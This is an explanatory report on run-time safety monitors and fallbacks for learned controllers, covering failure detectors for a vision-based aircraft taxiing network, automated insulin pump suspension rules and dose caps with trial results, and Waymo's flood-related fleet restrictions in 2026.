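This failure detector gives each image a probability of failure. With the usual threshold of 50 percent, it raises an alarm when failure is more likely than not. The researchers wanted it to detect 99.5 percent of failure images, so they lowered the threshold to 1.9 percent, where it detected at least that share in a separate set of images with known outcomes. The table gives the results for clear evenings, with "missed" as a share of the failure images and "misjudged" as a share of all images.

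| Airport | Missed, 50% threshold | Misjudged, 50% threshold | Missed, 1.9% threshold | Misjudged, 1.9% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grant County | 1.2% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| Atlanta | 0.6% | 2.5% | 0.1% | 5.7% |
| Eielson, Alaska | 1.9% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Newark (new) | 4.7% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 11.0% |
| San Francisco (new) | 0.6% | 15.2% | 0.1% | 27.7% |

At San Francisco, the detector missed almost no failures, but at the lower threshold it raised false alarms on more than a quarter of all images. The test images came from random positions and headings, many of them unusual, so the false alarm rate in ordinary taxiing could be different.

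The 99.5 percent target is statistically guaranteed only for images from the same conditions as those used to set the threshold. At Newark, the detector missed nearly four times as many failures as the target allows. Adding images from the test conditions and resetting the threshold reduced the misses there to 1.3 percent but raised the share of misjudged images to 15.2 percent. An operator would need images from a new airport, with known outcomes, before using the system there.

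When the detector raises an alarm, a simple fallback lowers the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s per image. If the alarms stop, TaxiNet resumes normal control. In one test at Grant County, this reduced the share of starting states from which the aircraft left the runway from 25.75 to 14.83 percent. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023) reports that an earlier version, tested with a less sensitive detector, reduced the share to 18.24 percent.

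More than half of the failure states remained, even though the newer detector missed only about 1 percent of failure images. Slow braking probably accounts for many of them. The system processes 25 images per second, so continuous alarms slow the aircraft at 0.25 m/s². At that rate, stopping from 5 m/s takes 20 seconds and 50 m, and an aircraft pointing 20° away from the centreline moves about 1.7 m closer to the edge in the first second. In other cases, the aircraft starts so close to the edge that steering can't prevent a failure. A better detector wouldn't help in either situation, though firmer braking would help in the first.

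The researchers also tried steering by a simulated GPS position whenever the detector fired, which greatly reduced the number of failure states. They added a new random error to each reading, so the errors tended to cancel out over time. Real GPS errors often persist for minutes and could push the aircraft steadily to one side.

The detector's own errors clustered around the boundary between safe and unsafe states, where nearly identical images can have different outcomes. It also performed poorly on a runway whose yellow lines confused TaxiNet, because none of the training runways had yellow lines.

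### Operating rules from NASA's tests

NASA researchers turned similar test results into rules that an engineer can read. Their analysis tool ran a centreline tracker in the simulator, at about three minutes per run, and used earlier results to choose each new test. It focused on conditions near the boundary between success and failure, which reduced the number of runs needed.

He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, list the resulting rules, including these:

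| Finding | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| The success rate drops in the afternoon | Operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. |
| Some starting positions and headings lead to failure | Start only inside the region that the tests found safe |
| Dirt on certain parts of the lens disrupts one network | Switch to a second network that is less sensitive to dirt |
| The network may fail in fog | Operate only if the image is sharp enough |

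The first rule is a scope restriction that uses the time of day as a proxy for lighting. It is easy to check but crude, because the sun's position at 2:30 p.m. depends on the season and the place, and the direction of the shadow relative to the aircraft depends on the runway. The rule also has no safety margin. He and Schumann report that performance falls after 2 p.m., half an hour before the rule stops the system, and the earlier tests found performance satisfactory only until about 1 p.m.

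The rule for dirt shows how detailed testing can prevent false interventions. The researchers moved a black square across the image and mapped where it caused failures. Most positions were harmless, but some near the horizon and the front wheel were not. A monitor that reacted to every spot would stop the aircraft needlessly, so their monitor weighs each spot by its location and ignores brief disturbances.

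One rule raises an alarm only if a heading error of more than 10° lasts longer than 10 seconds. This prevents false alarms from momentary errors, but the alarm could come too late if the error persists. In 10 seconds, an aircraft moving at 5 m/s and pointing 10° off the centreline travels 8.7 m sideways, nearly the distance from the centreline to the edge of the Grant County runway.

Another rule limits how long the aircraft may stay near the right edge while pointing further right. It takes the position and heading from TaxiNet's output. If TaxiNet misclassifies an aircraft at the far right as being on the centreline, as it did for 24 percent of such images in Boeing's data, the rule is not triggered. He and Schumann do not report how often their rules intervened or missed a failure.

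### Detecting unfamiliar images

The detector that had learned from known failures did not work on the yellow lines. Another kind of monitor detects images unlike the training data, without predicting whether they will cause a failure. Koutsoukos describes such monitors in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, and a group at Vanderbilt University evaluated them on airport images and other data.

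One type of monitor uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short summary and then reconstructs the image from it. The network reconstructs unfamiliar scenes less accurately than familiar ones, so the reconstruction error measures how unusual an image is. The monitor compares this error with the errors for a set of ordinary images. If only 4 out of 1,000 ordinary images have an error at least as large as the new image's, the new image is probably unusual, and several such images in a row justify an alarm.

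The Collins team used this kind of monitor only to check whether the current image resembles TaxiNet's training data. After slowing or halting the aircraft, the system uses the result to decide whether it can return to normal operation.

An image's unfamiliarity is an unreliable sign of danger, though. A new kind of cloud might look strange without affecting the steering, while the misleading stripe appeared in ordinary, well-lit morning images. Chakraborty and colleagues compared their detector with a method that flags images on which TaxiNet's output is unusually sensitive to changes in its learned weights. That method did better than two other alternatives but still misjudged many states, particularly on the left side of the runway. A system could use both kinds of detector, one for known failures and another for new scenes, but it would raise more false alarms.

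### One camera for the network and its check

Most of these checks depend on the same camera as TaxiNet, so one cause can make both fail. Suppose TaxiNet makes a dangerous error in 1 percent of situations and the check misses 1 percent of those errors. If the misses are independent of what caused the error, 1 situation in 10,000 ends in an undetected error. But if a tenth of TaxiNet's errors come from glare that also makes the check fail, the figure rises to about 11 in 10,000. Improving the check in good light would hardly reduce that figure.

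Using several networks does not remove the problem. Chakraborty and colleagues trained five versions of TaxiNet from different random starting points and treated disagreement between them as a warning. But all five confidently gave similar wrong answers in some dangerous states, and they disagreed in some safe states near the middle of the runway.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby argue for greater separation in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). In their view, engineers can rely on a critical component only if they understand its behaviour almost completely, which is infeasible for a neural network. They would therefore trust the network as little as possible and guard it with layers of simpler systems, some conventionally engineered and thoroughly verified. Where a guard needs machine learning to perceive its surroundings, they recommend diverse methods and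 narrow operating conditions to limit how much depends on any one method.

The checks on TaxiNet differ widely in what they share with it:

| Check | What it uses | What it shares with TaxiNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collins monitors | GPS, camera images, inertial sensors | The camera, for one of three monitors |
| Guard of Păsăreanu and colleagues | TaxiNet's internal values | The camera and the network |
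| Detector of Chakraborty and colleagues | Camera images | The camera |
| NASA's rules | Clock, navigation data, image quality, TaxiNet's output | The camera and the network, for some rules |

Even in the Collins design, the monitors are not fully independent. Adding up GPS velocities lets small errors accumulate, so the system uses the computer-vision estimate to reset the GPS position. The inertial monitor starts from the better of the other two estimates. If the edge-detecting software mistook a side stripe for the centreline, as TaxiNet did, the error could spread to both of the other monitors.

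A check can still be useful if it shares a camera with TaxiNet. TaxiNet may misinterpret an image in which both the side stripe and the true centreline are visible, and a second program can interpret the same image correctly. The failure detector found about 99 percent of failure images using the same pictures as TaxiNet, because its training labels came from the aircraft's true path in the simulator. Glare, darkness or a dirty lens can remove the necessary information from the picture, and in those cases the check needs another sensor.

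A second reply is that an independent check is often unavailable. Cofer asks whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. Runway tracking is a favourable case because a map and GPS can locate the aircraft without a camera, but they can't detect a fuel truck on the taxiway. A check for obstacles needs its own camera, radar or other sensor, and perhaps its own neural network to interpret the data, which is why Bloomfield and Rushby accept learned guards in some cases.

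### What the aviation standards require

ASTM F3269 is an industry standard for run-time assurance in aircraft. According to He and Schumann, its 2017 edition requires developers to treat the output of a component they cannot fully verify as untrusted. Separately certified conventional software must monitor the component continuously and switch to a trusted fallback when necessary. A 2021 edition extended the standard from unmanned aircraft to aircraft in general. According to Cofer, the goal was for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to accept such monitors as sufficient, so that developers could improve the complex component without having the whole aircraft recertified.

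Chakraborty and colleagues' failure detector would not meet this requirement by itself because it is also a neural network. The Collins monitors fit the requirement better because they use conventional algorithms.

The timing of checks matters as much as the type of software. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by Slagel, White and colleagues, proves general conditions under which switching to a fallback keeps an aircraft safe, whatever the untrusted controller does. As in SOTER, the switch has to allow for what the controller could do before the next check. For a drone following another one, the proof revealed a limit on the time between checks. NASA's centreline monitor reads its signals once per second, and an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s travels 5 m between readings.

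The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) begins with the learned component itself. Its 2021 guidance covers systems in which AI assists a person. Developers should assess the system's hazards, define the conditions that the training data must cover, test the trained network and give quantified guarantees of its performance on new data. If they decide that this evidence is insufficient, they must add another safeguard, such as a run-time monitor with a fallback. EASA extended the guidance in 2024 to systems in which people and AI work as a team, and in November 2025 began consulting on formal specifications.

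ASTM's approach requires a trusted check because the component is untrusted, while EASA's requires evidence about the component and adds a check where that evidence is insufficient. TaxiNet would have difficulty meeting EASA's requirement for quantified guarantees because its performance varies so much with the light and the runway. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) addresses the safety case for a system at level A, the most demanding level, which applies where a failure could be catastrophic.

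Boeing has moved from simulation to real aircraft. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that an automated taxi system was demonstrated on a Cessna Caravan at NASA's Ames Research Center, as part of a project with EASA to develop requirements for safety-related AI. According to Boeing (2025), pilots would constantly monitor the system, as they do with an autopilot in flight. A pilot looking through the windscreen does not depend on the aircraft's camera, but would have to stay alert even though the system almost always works correctly.

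## Insulin pumps that withhold a dose

The checks on TaxiNet ran mostly in simulators. Automated insulin pumps also have run-time checks, and researchers have used randomised trials to measure how those checks affect patients.

In type 1 diabetes, the pancreas stops producing insulin, the hormone that lets the body's tissues absorb glucose from the blood. An automated insulin delivery system supplies insulin in a loop that repeats every few minutes. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, a dosing algorithm calculates how much insulin the person needs, and a pump injects it. The pump delivers a small, steady background dose, called basal insulin, and larger doses, called boluses, for meals. Most commercial systems adjust basal insulin automatically but rely on the user to announce meals and estimate the carbohydrates in them. The usual target is a glucose level between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

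### Why an overdose is the urgent danger

Too little insulin can kill a person in days, but too much can kill in hours (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024, *GlucOS*). An overdose causes low glucose, which can lead to unconsciousness, seizures and death. Delivered insulin cannot be removed, and it can take up to six hours to act fully. Most pumps can raise glucose only by stopping delivery and waiting. If enough insulin is still active, the pump may therefore be unable to prevent low glucose even in a person with a normal reading of 110 mg/dL. Eating sugar would solve the problem, but a person who is asleep can't do that.

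Developers know the main limitations of these systems beforehand. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, list noisy sensors whose readings lag behind, slow insulin action, wrong carbohydrate estimates, and exercise and meals that the algorithm can't observe. Each one suggests a protection:

| Known limitation | What can go wrong | Protection |
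| --- | --- | --- |
| Insulin acts slowly | Glucose keeps falling after delivery stops | Suspend insulin early, on a prediction |
| The sensor is noisy and lags | During a fall, true glucose is lower than the reading | Add a margin above the low limit |
| The algorithm can't see meals | It doses for a meal that never comes, or misjudges its size | Cap the total dose |
| The algorithm can't see exercise | A normal dose becomes too strong | Let the user select a cautious exercise setting |
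| Sensor data are missing or implausible | The algorithm doses on wrong information | Return to a preset dose |

### A suspension rule with numbers

The earliest of these checks, low-glucose suspend, stopped the basal insulin once the sensor reading had fallen to a set limit. Predictive suspension acts sooner. *Severe Hypoglycemia*, a review of the problem in children and adolescents, gives the rule for Medtronic's MiniMed 640G pump. The user sets a low limit, and the pump suspends basal insulin when two conditions hold:

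- The sensor reading is no more than 70 mg/dL above the limit.
- The algorithm predicts that in 30 minutes it will be no more than 20 mg/dL above the limit.

With a limit of 60 mg/dL, the thresholds are 130 mg/dL now and 80 mg/dL in half an hour. Suppose that glucose is falling by 1 mg/dL per minute and the algorithm simply extends the line:

| Time | Sensor reading | Prediction for 30 minutes later | Decision |
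| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 min | 119 | 89 | Continue |
| 5 min | 114 | 84 | Continue |
| 10 min | 109 | 79 | Suspend |

A pump that waited for a reading of 60 would suspend 49 minutes later. If the person's basal dose is 1 unit per hour and each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, the earlier suspension withholds an extra 0.8 units. This eventually leaves glucose about 40 mg/dL higher, although much of the effect takes hours to appear.

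The margin of 20 mg/dL also allows for some sensor delay. If readings lag by 10 minutes, true glucose is 99 when the sensor shows 109, and at the same rate it will be 69 half an hour later, still above the limit of 60. The rule fails if glucose falls faster. At 3 mg/dL per minute, the first condition prevents suspension until the sensor shows 130, when true glucose is 100 and will reach 60 in 13 minutes.

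If the user does nothing, the 640G resumes basal insulin after at most two hours. Stopping insulin can't be a permanent fallback, because a person without it develops dangerously high glucose and eventually ketoacidosis, in which acids build up in the blood. The limit also means that a suspension can withhold at most 2 units in this example, so a user who took 4 units too many for a meal would still have to eat something.

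### Trials of predictive suspension

Forlenza, Li and colleagues reported the PROLOG trial in 2018. It tested Basal-IQ, an algorithm that stops insulin delivery from a Tandem Diabetes Care pump if it predicts that glucose will be below 80 mg/dL within 30 minutes. The 103 participants, aged 6 to 72, used the pump and sensor at home for three weeks with the algorithm and three weeks without it, in random order. Because the equipment was otherwise the same, the comparison isolates the algorithm's effect.

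Glucose was below 70 mg/dL for a median of 3.2 percent of the time without suspension and 2.6 percent with it, or about 46 and 37 minutes a day. Neither average glucose nor the time above 180 mg/dL increased significantly. The only severe episode of low glucose occurred during the weeks without suspension, but one event is too few to establish a difference.

The pump suspended insulin for an average of 104 minutes a day, far longer than the time with glucose below 70 mg/dL that it prevented. Some of those suspensions were probably false interventions, but they did little harm because the pump withheld only a small amount of insulin each time and resumed delivery as soon as glucose began to rise.

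An earlier trial of a different algorithm, which ran at night on a bedside laptop, did find a cost. *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps*, a review, gives the results for the participants over 14:

| | Without suspension | With suspension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nights with a reading below 60 mg/dL | 33% | 21% |
| Nights followed by a morning level above 180 mg/dL | 21% | 27% |

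Per 100 nights, the check prevented 12 nights with low glucose and added 6 mornings with high glucose. Among participants aged 11 to 14, the share of mornings with high glucose rose from 32 to 42 percent. The researchers found no significant rise in morning ketones, the acids that cause ketoacidosis, and no serious adverse events. These results make the trade-off a good one, because low glucose can kill much faster than high glucose.

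The evidence for suspension is broad, though manufacturers supported much of it. *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, a systematic review, found 11 studies of the two kinds of suspension, with 1,130 participants. Ten of the studies were randomised. Manufacturers funded five trials and gave equipment or other in-kind support to three more.

Complete automated systems, which can also increase insulin, have produced larger differences. In *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, a six-month randomised trial published in December 2025, people using Medtronic's MiniMed 670G or 770G spent about 69 fewer minutes a day below 70 mg/dL (4.8 percentage points less time) than people who injected insulin by hand. This result applies to participants whose long-term glucose was already fairly well controlled. The two groups differed in their whole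 method of treatment, so the result doesn't show how much the protections contributed.

### Capping the dose

Suspending delivery can come too late if the algorithm has already given a large overdose, so designers also limit how much insulin it can deliver. The 670G's algorithm has adaptive insulin limits, according to *Intelligent Insulin vs. Artificial Intelligence for Type 1 Diabetes*.

Venugopalan and colleagues describe a cap in full for GlucOS, an experimental system that lets users choose their own dosing model, including an unverified neural network. The network is meant to anticipate meals. A simple, trusted model runs alongside it and calculates doses only from measured glucose and the insulin still active. Every five minutes, GlucOS calculates how much more insulin the network has requested over the past three hours than the simple model would have. If the excess goes above three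 hours' worth of basal insulin, GlucOS reduces the network's doses to fit that limit.

The cap relies on the fact that food determines how much insulin a person needs, so two correct algorithms should deliver about the same total over a long enough period, even if one doses earlier. If the network predicts a meal that never comes, the body's steady release of glucose should use up the extra insulin over the next three hours.

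With a basal dose of 1 unit per hour, the network can be 3 units ahead. At 50 mg/dL per unit, that is enough to lower glucose by 150 mg/dL if nothing offsets it. The body's glucose production offsets it only gradually, and Venugopalan and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong prediction could still cause low glucose. A tighter cap would be safer but would let the network give less insulin before a real meal. The design also depends on an accurate glucose sensor, since the trusted model relies on its readings as much as the network does.

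Seven people have used GlucOS in daily life. The neural network controlled glucose better than the simple model in simulation and for one person in real use. These results are encouraging but provide little evidence about rare overdoses.

### The preset dose and the users who gave up

A pump that loses its sensor data can't determine whether to give more insulin or less, so it usually falls back to the basal dose that the user and their doctor programmed in advance. The Omnipod 5 does this after 20 minutes without sensor data and while a new sensor warms up, according to a regulatory summary reproduced by Innolitics, a medical-device consultancy. It then delivers no more than the preset dose, and it returns to full automation when a valid reading arrives. It also has an exercise setting that reduces insulin and raises the glucose target to 150 mg/dL, but the user has to turn it on.

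Medtronic's early systems required more work from their users. The 670G, the first automated system on the market, went on sale in 2017 with a sensor that needed calibrating two to four times a day, according to *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*. Calibration meant pricking a finger and entering the result. Medtronic's fallback dose, called Safe Basal, also had a time limit, and the pump left automatic mode if the user didn't fix the underlying problem before then.

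These exits continued in the system's successor. In its main trial, *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, participants left automatic mode 1.2 times a week on average. Missing calibrations and expired sensors, which both led to a Safe Basal timeout, accounted for 0.5 exits a week, and users switching the mode off accounted for another 0.3. About a quarter of exits happened at night, roughly one every three weeks. Participants still spent more than 94 percent of their time in automatic mode.

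Up to a third of first-generation users stopped using the algorithm within three to six months, according to the review *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes*, and in some groups, particularly younger ones, average use fell to 50 percent by six months. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* followed 71 children. Their time in automatic mode fell from 78 percent at four weeks to 63 percent at six months, and ten eventually gave up.

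These patients stopped using their systems, as fighter pilots threatened to do with one that pulled up too early. The protections were only part of the reason. People also blamed the cost, supply problems, uncomfortable sensors, an unexpectedly high workload and disappointing results. Preliminary studies found that people with higher long-term glucose, who had the most to gain from the algorithm, used it less, perhaps because keeping it running took them more effort.

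Later designs interrupt users less often. *New closed-loop insulin systems* describes a trial that compared the 670G with its successor and found fewer system alerts with the newer model and about the same time with low glucose. In *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System*, 4,120 users spent 94 percent of their time in automatic mode. The pump triggered only 0.4 exits from that mode per user each week, and users triggered 0.5. Better sensors and algorithms therefore seem to have reduced the interruptions without making the systems less safe.

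### What the US regulator requires

In the United States, a dosing algorithm can be a medical device in its own right, separate from the sensor and the pump. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created the category in December 2019 for Tandem's Control-IQ algorithm and set out the requirements in FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022). A manufacturer has to meet them before it can sell a controller by this route:

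- **Clinical data** must represent the people who will use the controller and the situations they will use it in. The label must advise against use in children unless evidence shows that they can use it safely.
- **Hazard tracing** must show that the design controls every hazard adequately, and that the manufacturer has validated each control in the final version.
- **Lost or abnormal data** must not make treatment unsafe. The manufacturer has to test what happens when a connection fails and returns, and the controller must keep operating safely if it receives data outside the specified bounds.
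- **Connected devices** must normally be sensors and pumps that FDA has cleared for this purpose.
- **Records** must include commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections, so that investigators can find the cause of a failure.

The manufacturer also has to show in a study that intended users can operate the controller safely, and FDA can require further data after launch to look for rare harms.

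The regulation sets no suspension threshold and no maximum dose. Manufacturers choose both and have to justify them with the hazard analysis and clinical data. This leaves room for better algorithms, but it makes the result depend on whether the manufacturer listed the right hazards.

FDA also treats the suspension check as something that can be a separate product. Its *Product Classification* has a separate entry for controllers that only suspend and resume insulin. In February 2026, FDA cleared Medtronic's predictive low-glucose algorithm as software without its own user interface, for use with compatible pumps (*510(k) Clearance Letter*, 2026).

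### Learned dosing in simulation

Reinforcement learning could produce controllers that need no meal announcements, but these controllers learn by making mistakes, so much of this work uses simulated patients.

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested whether limits that a controller learns for one patient also protect others. They used eight learning methods that penalise or restrict unsafe behaviour during training. Each controller recommended boluses and food, and was trained on a single simulated patient from its age group. On new patients, time in the target range fell by between 8 and 13 percentage points for seven of the methods, while the eighth had performed badly from the start.

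The researchers then added a shield that forecasts each patient's glucose and discourages any dose predicted to take it below 80 mg/dL. The clinical limit is 70, which leaves a 10 mg/dL margin for forecasts that are too high. If forecasts are too high by more than this margin at most 5 percent of the time, permitted doses lead to low glucose at most 5 percent of the time.

Even with this guarantee, a dangerous dose is less likely but still possible. The shield also stops checking forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because sensor noise made it overreact in that range. Below 60 mg/dL, a fixed rule blocks insulin and calls for sugar.

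For simulated type 1 patients, the shield raised time in range by 3 to 8 percentage points for six of the eight methods and made almost no difference for the other two. A simpler check with fixed thresholds often made control worse. It corrected high glucose with large doses that caused low glucose, then treated the low glucose with food. Real patients have unannounced meals and acute stress, and Kwon and colleagues warn that either could invalidate their shield's forecasts.

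Other designs differ mainly in when they act. *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhao, Chaw and colleagues, 2025) combines guidance during learning with a correction when glucose leaves the safe range. Huang and colleagues object that such a correction responds to the current reading and so can't prevent anything. Their limiter rejects doses predicted to take glucose below 54 mg/dL, and a separate safety controller takes over if every candidate dose is rejected. Simulated adults spent 72.5 percent of their time in range, 2.5 percentage points more than with the baseline controller, with no increase in severe highs or lows. But the threshold is low, and a dose predicted to bring someone to 60 mg/dL would pass. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025)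 instead applies a statistical check to every dose, allowing for forecasting errors.

### Learned dosing in patients

Some neural networks tested in patients are more conservative. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* describes a small randomised trial in which a neural network kept people's glucose in range 86.1 percent of the time, compared with 87.5 percent for an established algorithm, and needed one-sixth of the computation. Glucose was below 70 mg/dL 1.9 percent of the time with the neural network and 1.8 percent with the established algorithm.

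AIDANET, from the University of Virginia, uses a network small enough to run on existing pump hardware. The network is safe largely because it copies an algorithm that developers already understand. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that 99 percent of the network's small automatic doses differed from the original algorithm's by less than 0.032 units, and that none differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. For someone whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit, a difference that small changes glucose by less than 2 mg/dL.

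*Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) reports on six adults who used AIDANET for a week. Their glucose was in range 66.4 percent of the time, compared with 63.3 percent in a week of usual care, and below 70 mg/dL 1.6 percent of the time, compared with 0.9 percent. Both low-glucose figures are well under the American Diabetes Association's recommended maximum of 4 percent, and six people are too few to tell whether the difference between them is real.

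A larger study, *AI-Based Fully Closed Loop (FCL) Achieves Improved Glycemia vs. Hybrid Closed Loop*, had 34 participants, who spent five days in a supervised hotel and seven at home. They took no meal boluses, compared with four a day under usual care, and their average glucose fell from 177.9 to 163.8 mg/dL. Low glucose did not increase by more than the margin the researchers allowed.

*Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*, listed on Clinical Trials Finder, is a randomised trial that started in February 2025 and planned to enrol 16 adults. It compares AIDANET alone with AIDANET plus a component trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) to improve mealtime doses.

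## Waymo's flood and freeway restrictions in 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, restricted its driverless taxis in 2026 to keep them away from conditions they handled badly, first flooded roads and then freeway construction zones. It introduced each restriction within a day of the incidents that prompted it. Its cars still got stuck in floods later, partly because a warning came too late, and they drove into construction zones again after Waymo lifted the freeway restriction.

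Companies that find a safety defect in their vehicles must file a recall with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even if the fix doesn't require a trip to a workshop. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it can carry out a recall by changing the cars' software or restricting where they drive.

### The operational design domain in practice

A robotaxi's operational design domain can include limits on areas, types of road, speeds, hours and weather. California turns these limits into legal commitments. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* contains rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalised in April 2026. A company that wants to deploy automated vehicles has to:

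- identify the domain and certify that it designed the vehicles to be incapable of driving themselves outside it
- list conditions in which they can't drive reliably, such as bad weather, and describe how they recognise weather that requires them to stop
- describe what a vehicle does if it meets such conditions anyway, for example moving out of the traffic lanes or continuing to a safe place

A car can leave its domain without going anywhere it shouldn't, because a storm can begin in the middle of a trip.

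Maps enforce the fixed limits, because the route planner can't choose a road that the car's map marks as closed. In November 2025, the California DMV extended Waymo's permitted area to the whole San Francisco Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). A map can also show which roads tend to flood, but not whether they are flooded now, so Waymo has weather controls that change where and when its cars may operate.

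Under California's rules, a company needs approval to add a new area or type of road, or to remove a condition listed on its permit. The rules don't list lifting a restriction the company imposed on itself as requiring approval.

### A car that slowed down and drove on

On 20 April, during extreme weather in San Antonio, Texas, a Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and continued at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed on 6 May. The car was empty and nobody was hurt, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026).

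The sensors had detected the danger, but the car slowed down when it should have stopped. Waymo gives no cause in the filing, but it limits the defect to faster roads, where stopping in time is harder. A car that takes 0.5 s to react and brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 21 m to stop from 25 mph and 49 m from 40 mph. At the higher speed, it has to judge the depth of the water from more than twice as far away. It also can't brake hard for every puddle, because the car behind might hit it.

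Waymo restricted its fleet the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was elevated. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

Waymo could introduce the restriction quickly because it didn't have to change and retest the driving software. But the defect remained, so the cars were no better at handling any flood they encountered. Waymo called the restriction an interim remedy and wrote that it was developing a final one. In a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to submit an amended filing describing the final remedy.

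### A warning that came after the flood

On 20 May, a month after the San Antonio incident, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta and several Waymo cars got stuck. According to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), Waymo acknowledged that one car needed recovery and that the flood "temporarily waylaid" a handful of others. It said the storm was rapid and unpredicted, and that the streets flooded before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory.

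A weather restriction protects a car that is already on the road only if

time of warning + time needed to leave the road ≤ time of flooding.

A robotaxi with a passenger might need 20 minutes to finish its trip, so the warning has to come at least 20 minutes before the flooding starts. In Atlanta the advisory came after the flooding had started, so reacting to it faster would not have helped.

Unlike the car wipers used as a proxy for heavy rain, a flood advisory depends on how well forecasters predict the storm, so it may be issued after the danger begins. Waymo told AJC that these alerts were only one of the inputs to its weather monitoring, but the other inputs evidently didn't keep the cars off the flooded streets either.

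Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, was in one of the cars. Her commute normally took 20 minutes, but this one took two and a half hours because the car got stuck three times:

1. It tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church car park. A Waymo agent had to reverse it out.
2. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed and stopped for 5 to 10 minutes before getting out by itself.
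3. Under a bridge, it chose the lane with more water while other cars were getting through in the other lane. An agent had to reverse it out again.

Knudsen's account points to different weaknesses from the one in the recall. In San Antonio, the car detected the water and slowed down, but on Knudsen's second flooded road, her car apparently didn't detect the water. In the car park, the fallback took the car into the hazard. The April restriction was meant for faster roads, so even a timely alert might not have prevented the car park incident.

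The first incident gave Waymo a more direct trigger for restrictions. Once a car has got stuck in water, the operator knows the area is flooding, whatever the forecast. It could close nearby roads to the fleet and end that car's trip at the next safe place. Knudsen's car instead carried on at normal speed and got into worse trouble. Such a rule would still not protect the first car, which would have to recognise the water with its own sensors.

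Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how its cars would respond to flooding not caused by weather, such as a burst water main. California has had a partial remedy for such cases since July 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that emergency officials can electronically order robotaxi companies to avoid an area. The company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. A car at 40 mph travels 1.3 miles in that time, so the order mainly protects cars that are further away.

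Waymo paused its service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio that month, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports six cities rather than five.

### San Francisco's November storms

Waymo had more warning in San Francisco, where a storm on 18 November brought 58.7 mm of rain to the city centre, almost the average for all of November. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that the company monitored the storm for hours beforehand, reduced the number of cars on the road and stayed in contact with emergency agencies. It stopped the whole service shortly after 11 a.m.

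By then, streets had flooded, and the mayor said at least five Waymo cars had got stuck. One passenger's car stopped at a flooded junction, and Waymo's operators tried for half an hour before moving it remotely to the right-hand lane. Other cars blocked traffic at flooded junctions. Reducing the fleet had limited how many cars could get stuck, but it didn't protect the ones still driving.

Five days later, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. because forecasters expected more heavy rain and flooding. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) quotes the company as saying that operating responsibly "means knowing when to stay off the roads". This time Waymo acted early enough to keep its cars parked before the storm. But the suspension stopped all service, including on streets that might have stayed dry, and Waymo announced no end date.

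Waymo applied different thresholds to similar information in its two November responses. Forecasts of heavy rain led it to reduce its fleet on 18 November and suspend service on 23 November. Waymo has not published how severe a forecast must be to trigger either response, so outsiders can't check whether it has adopted the stricter rule or made an exception for a particularly bad week.

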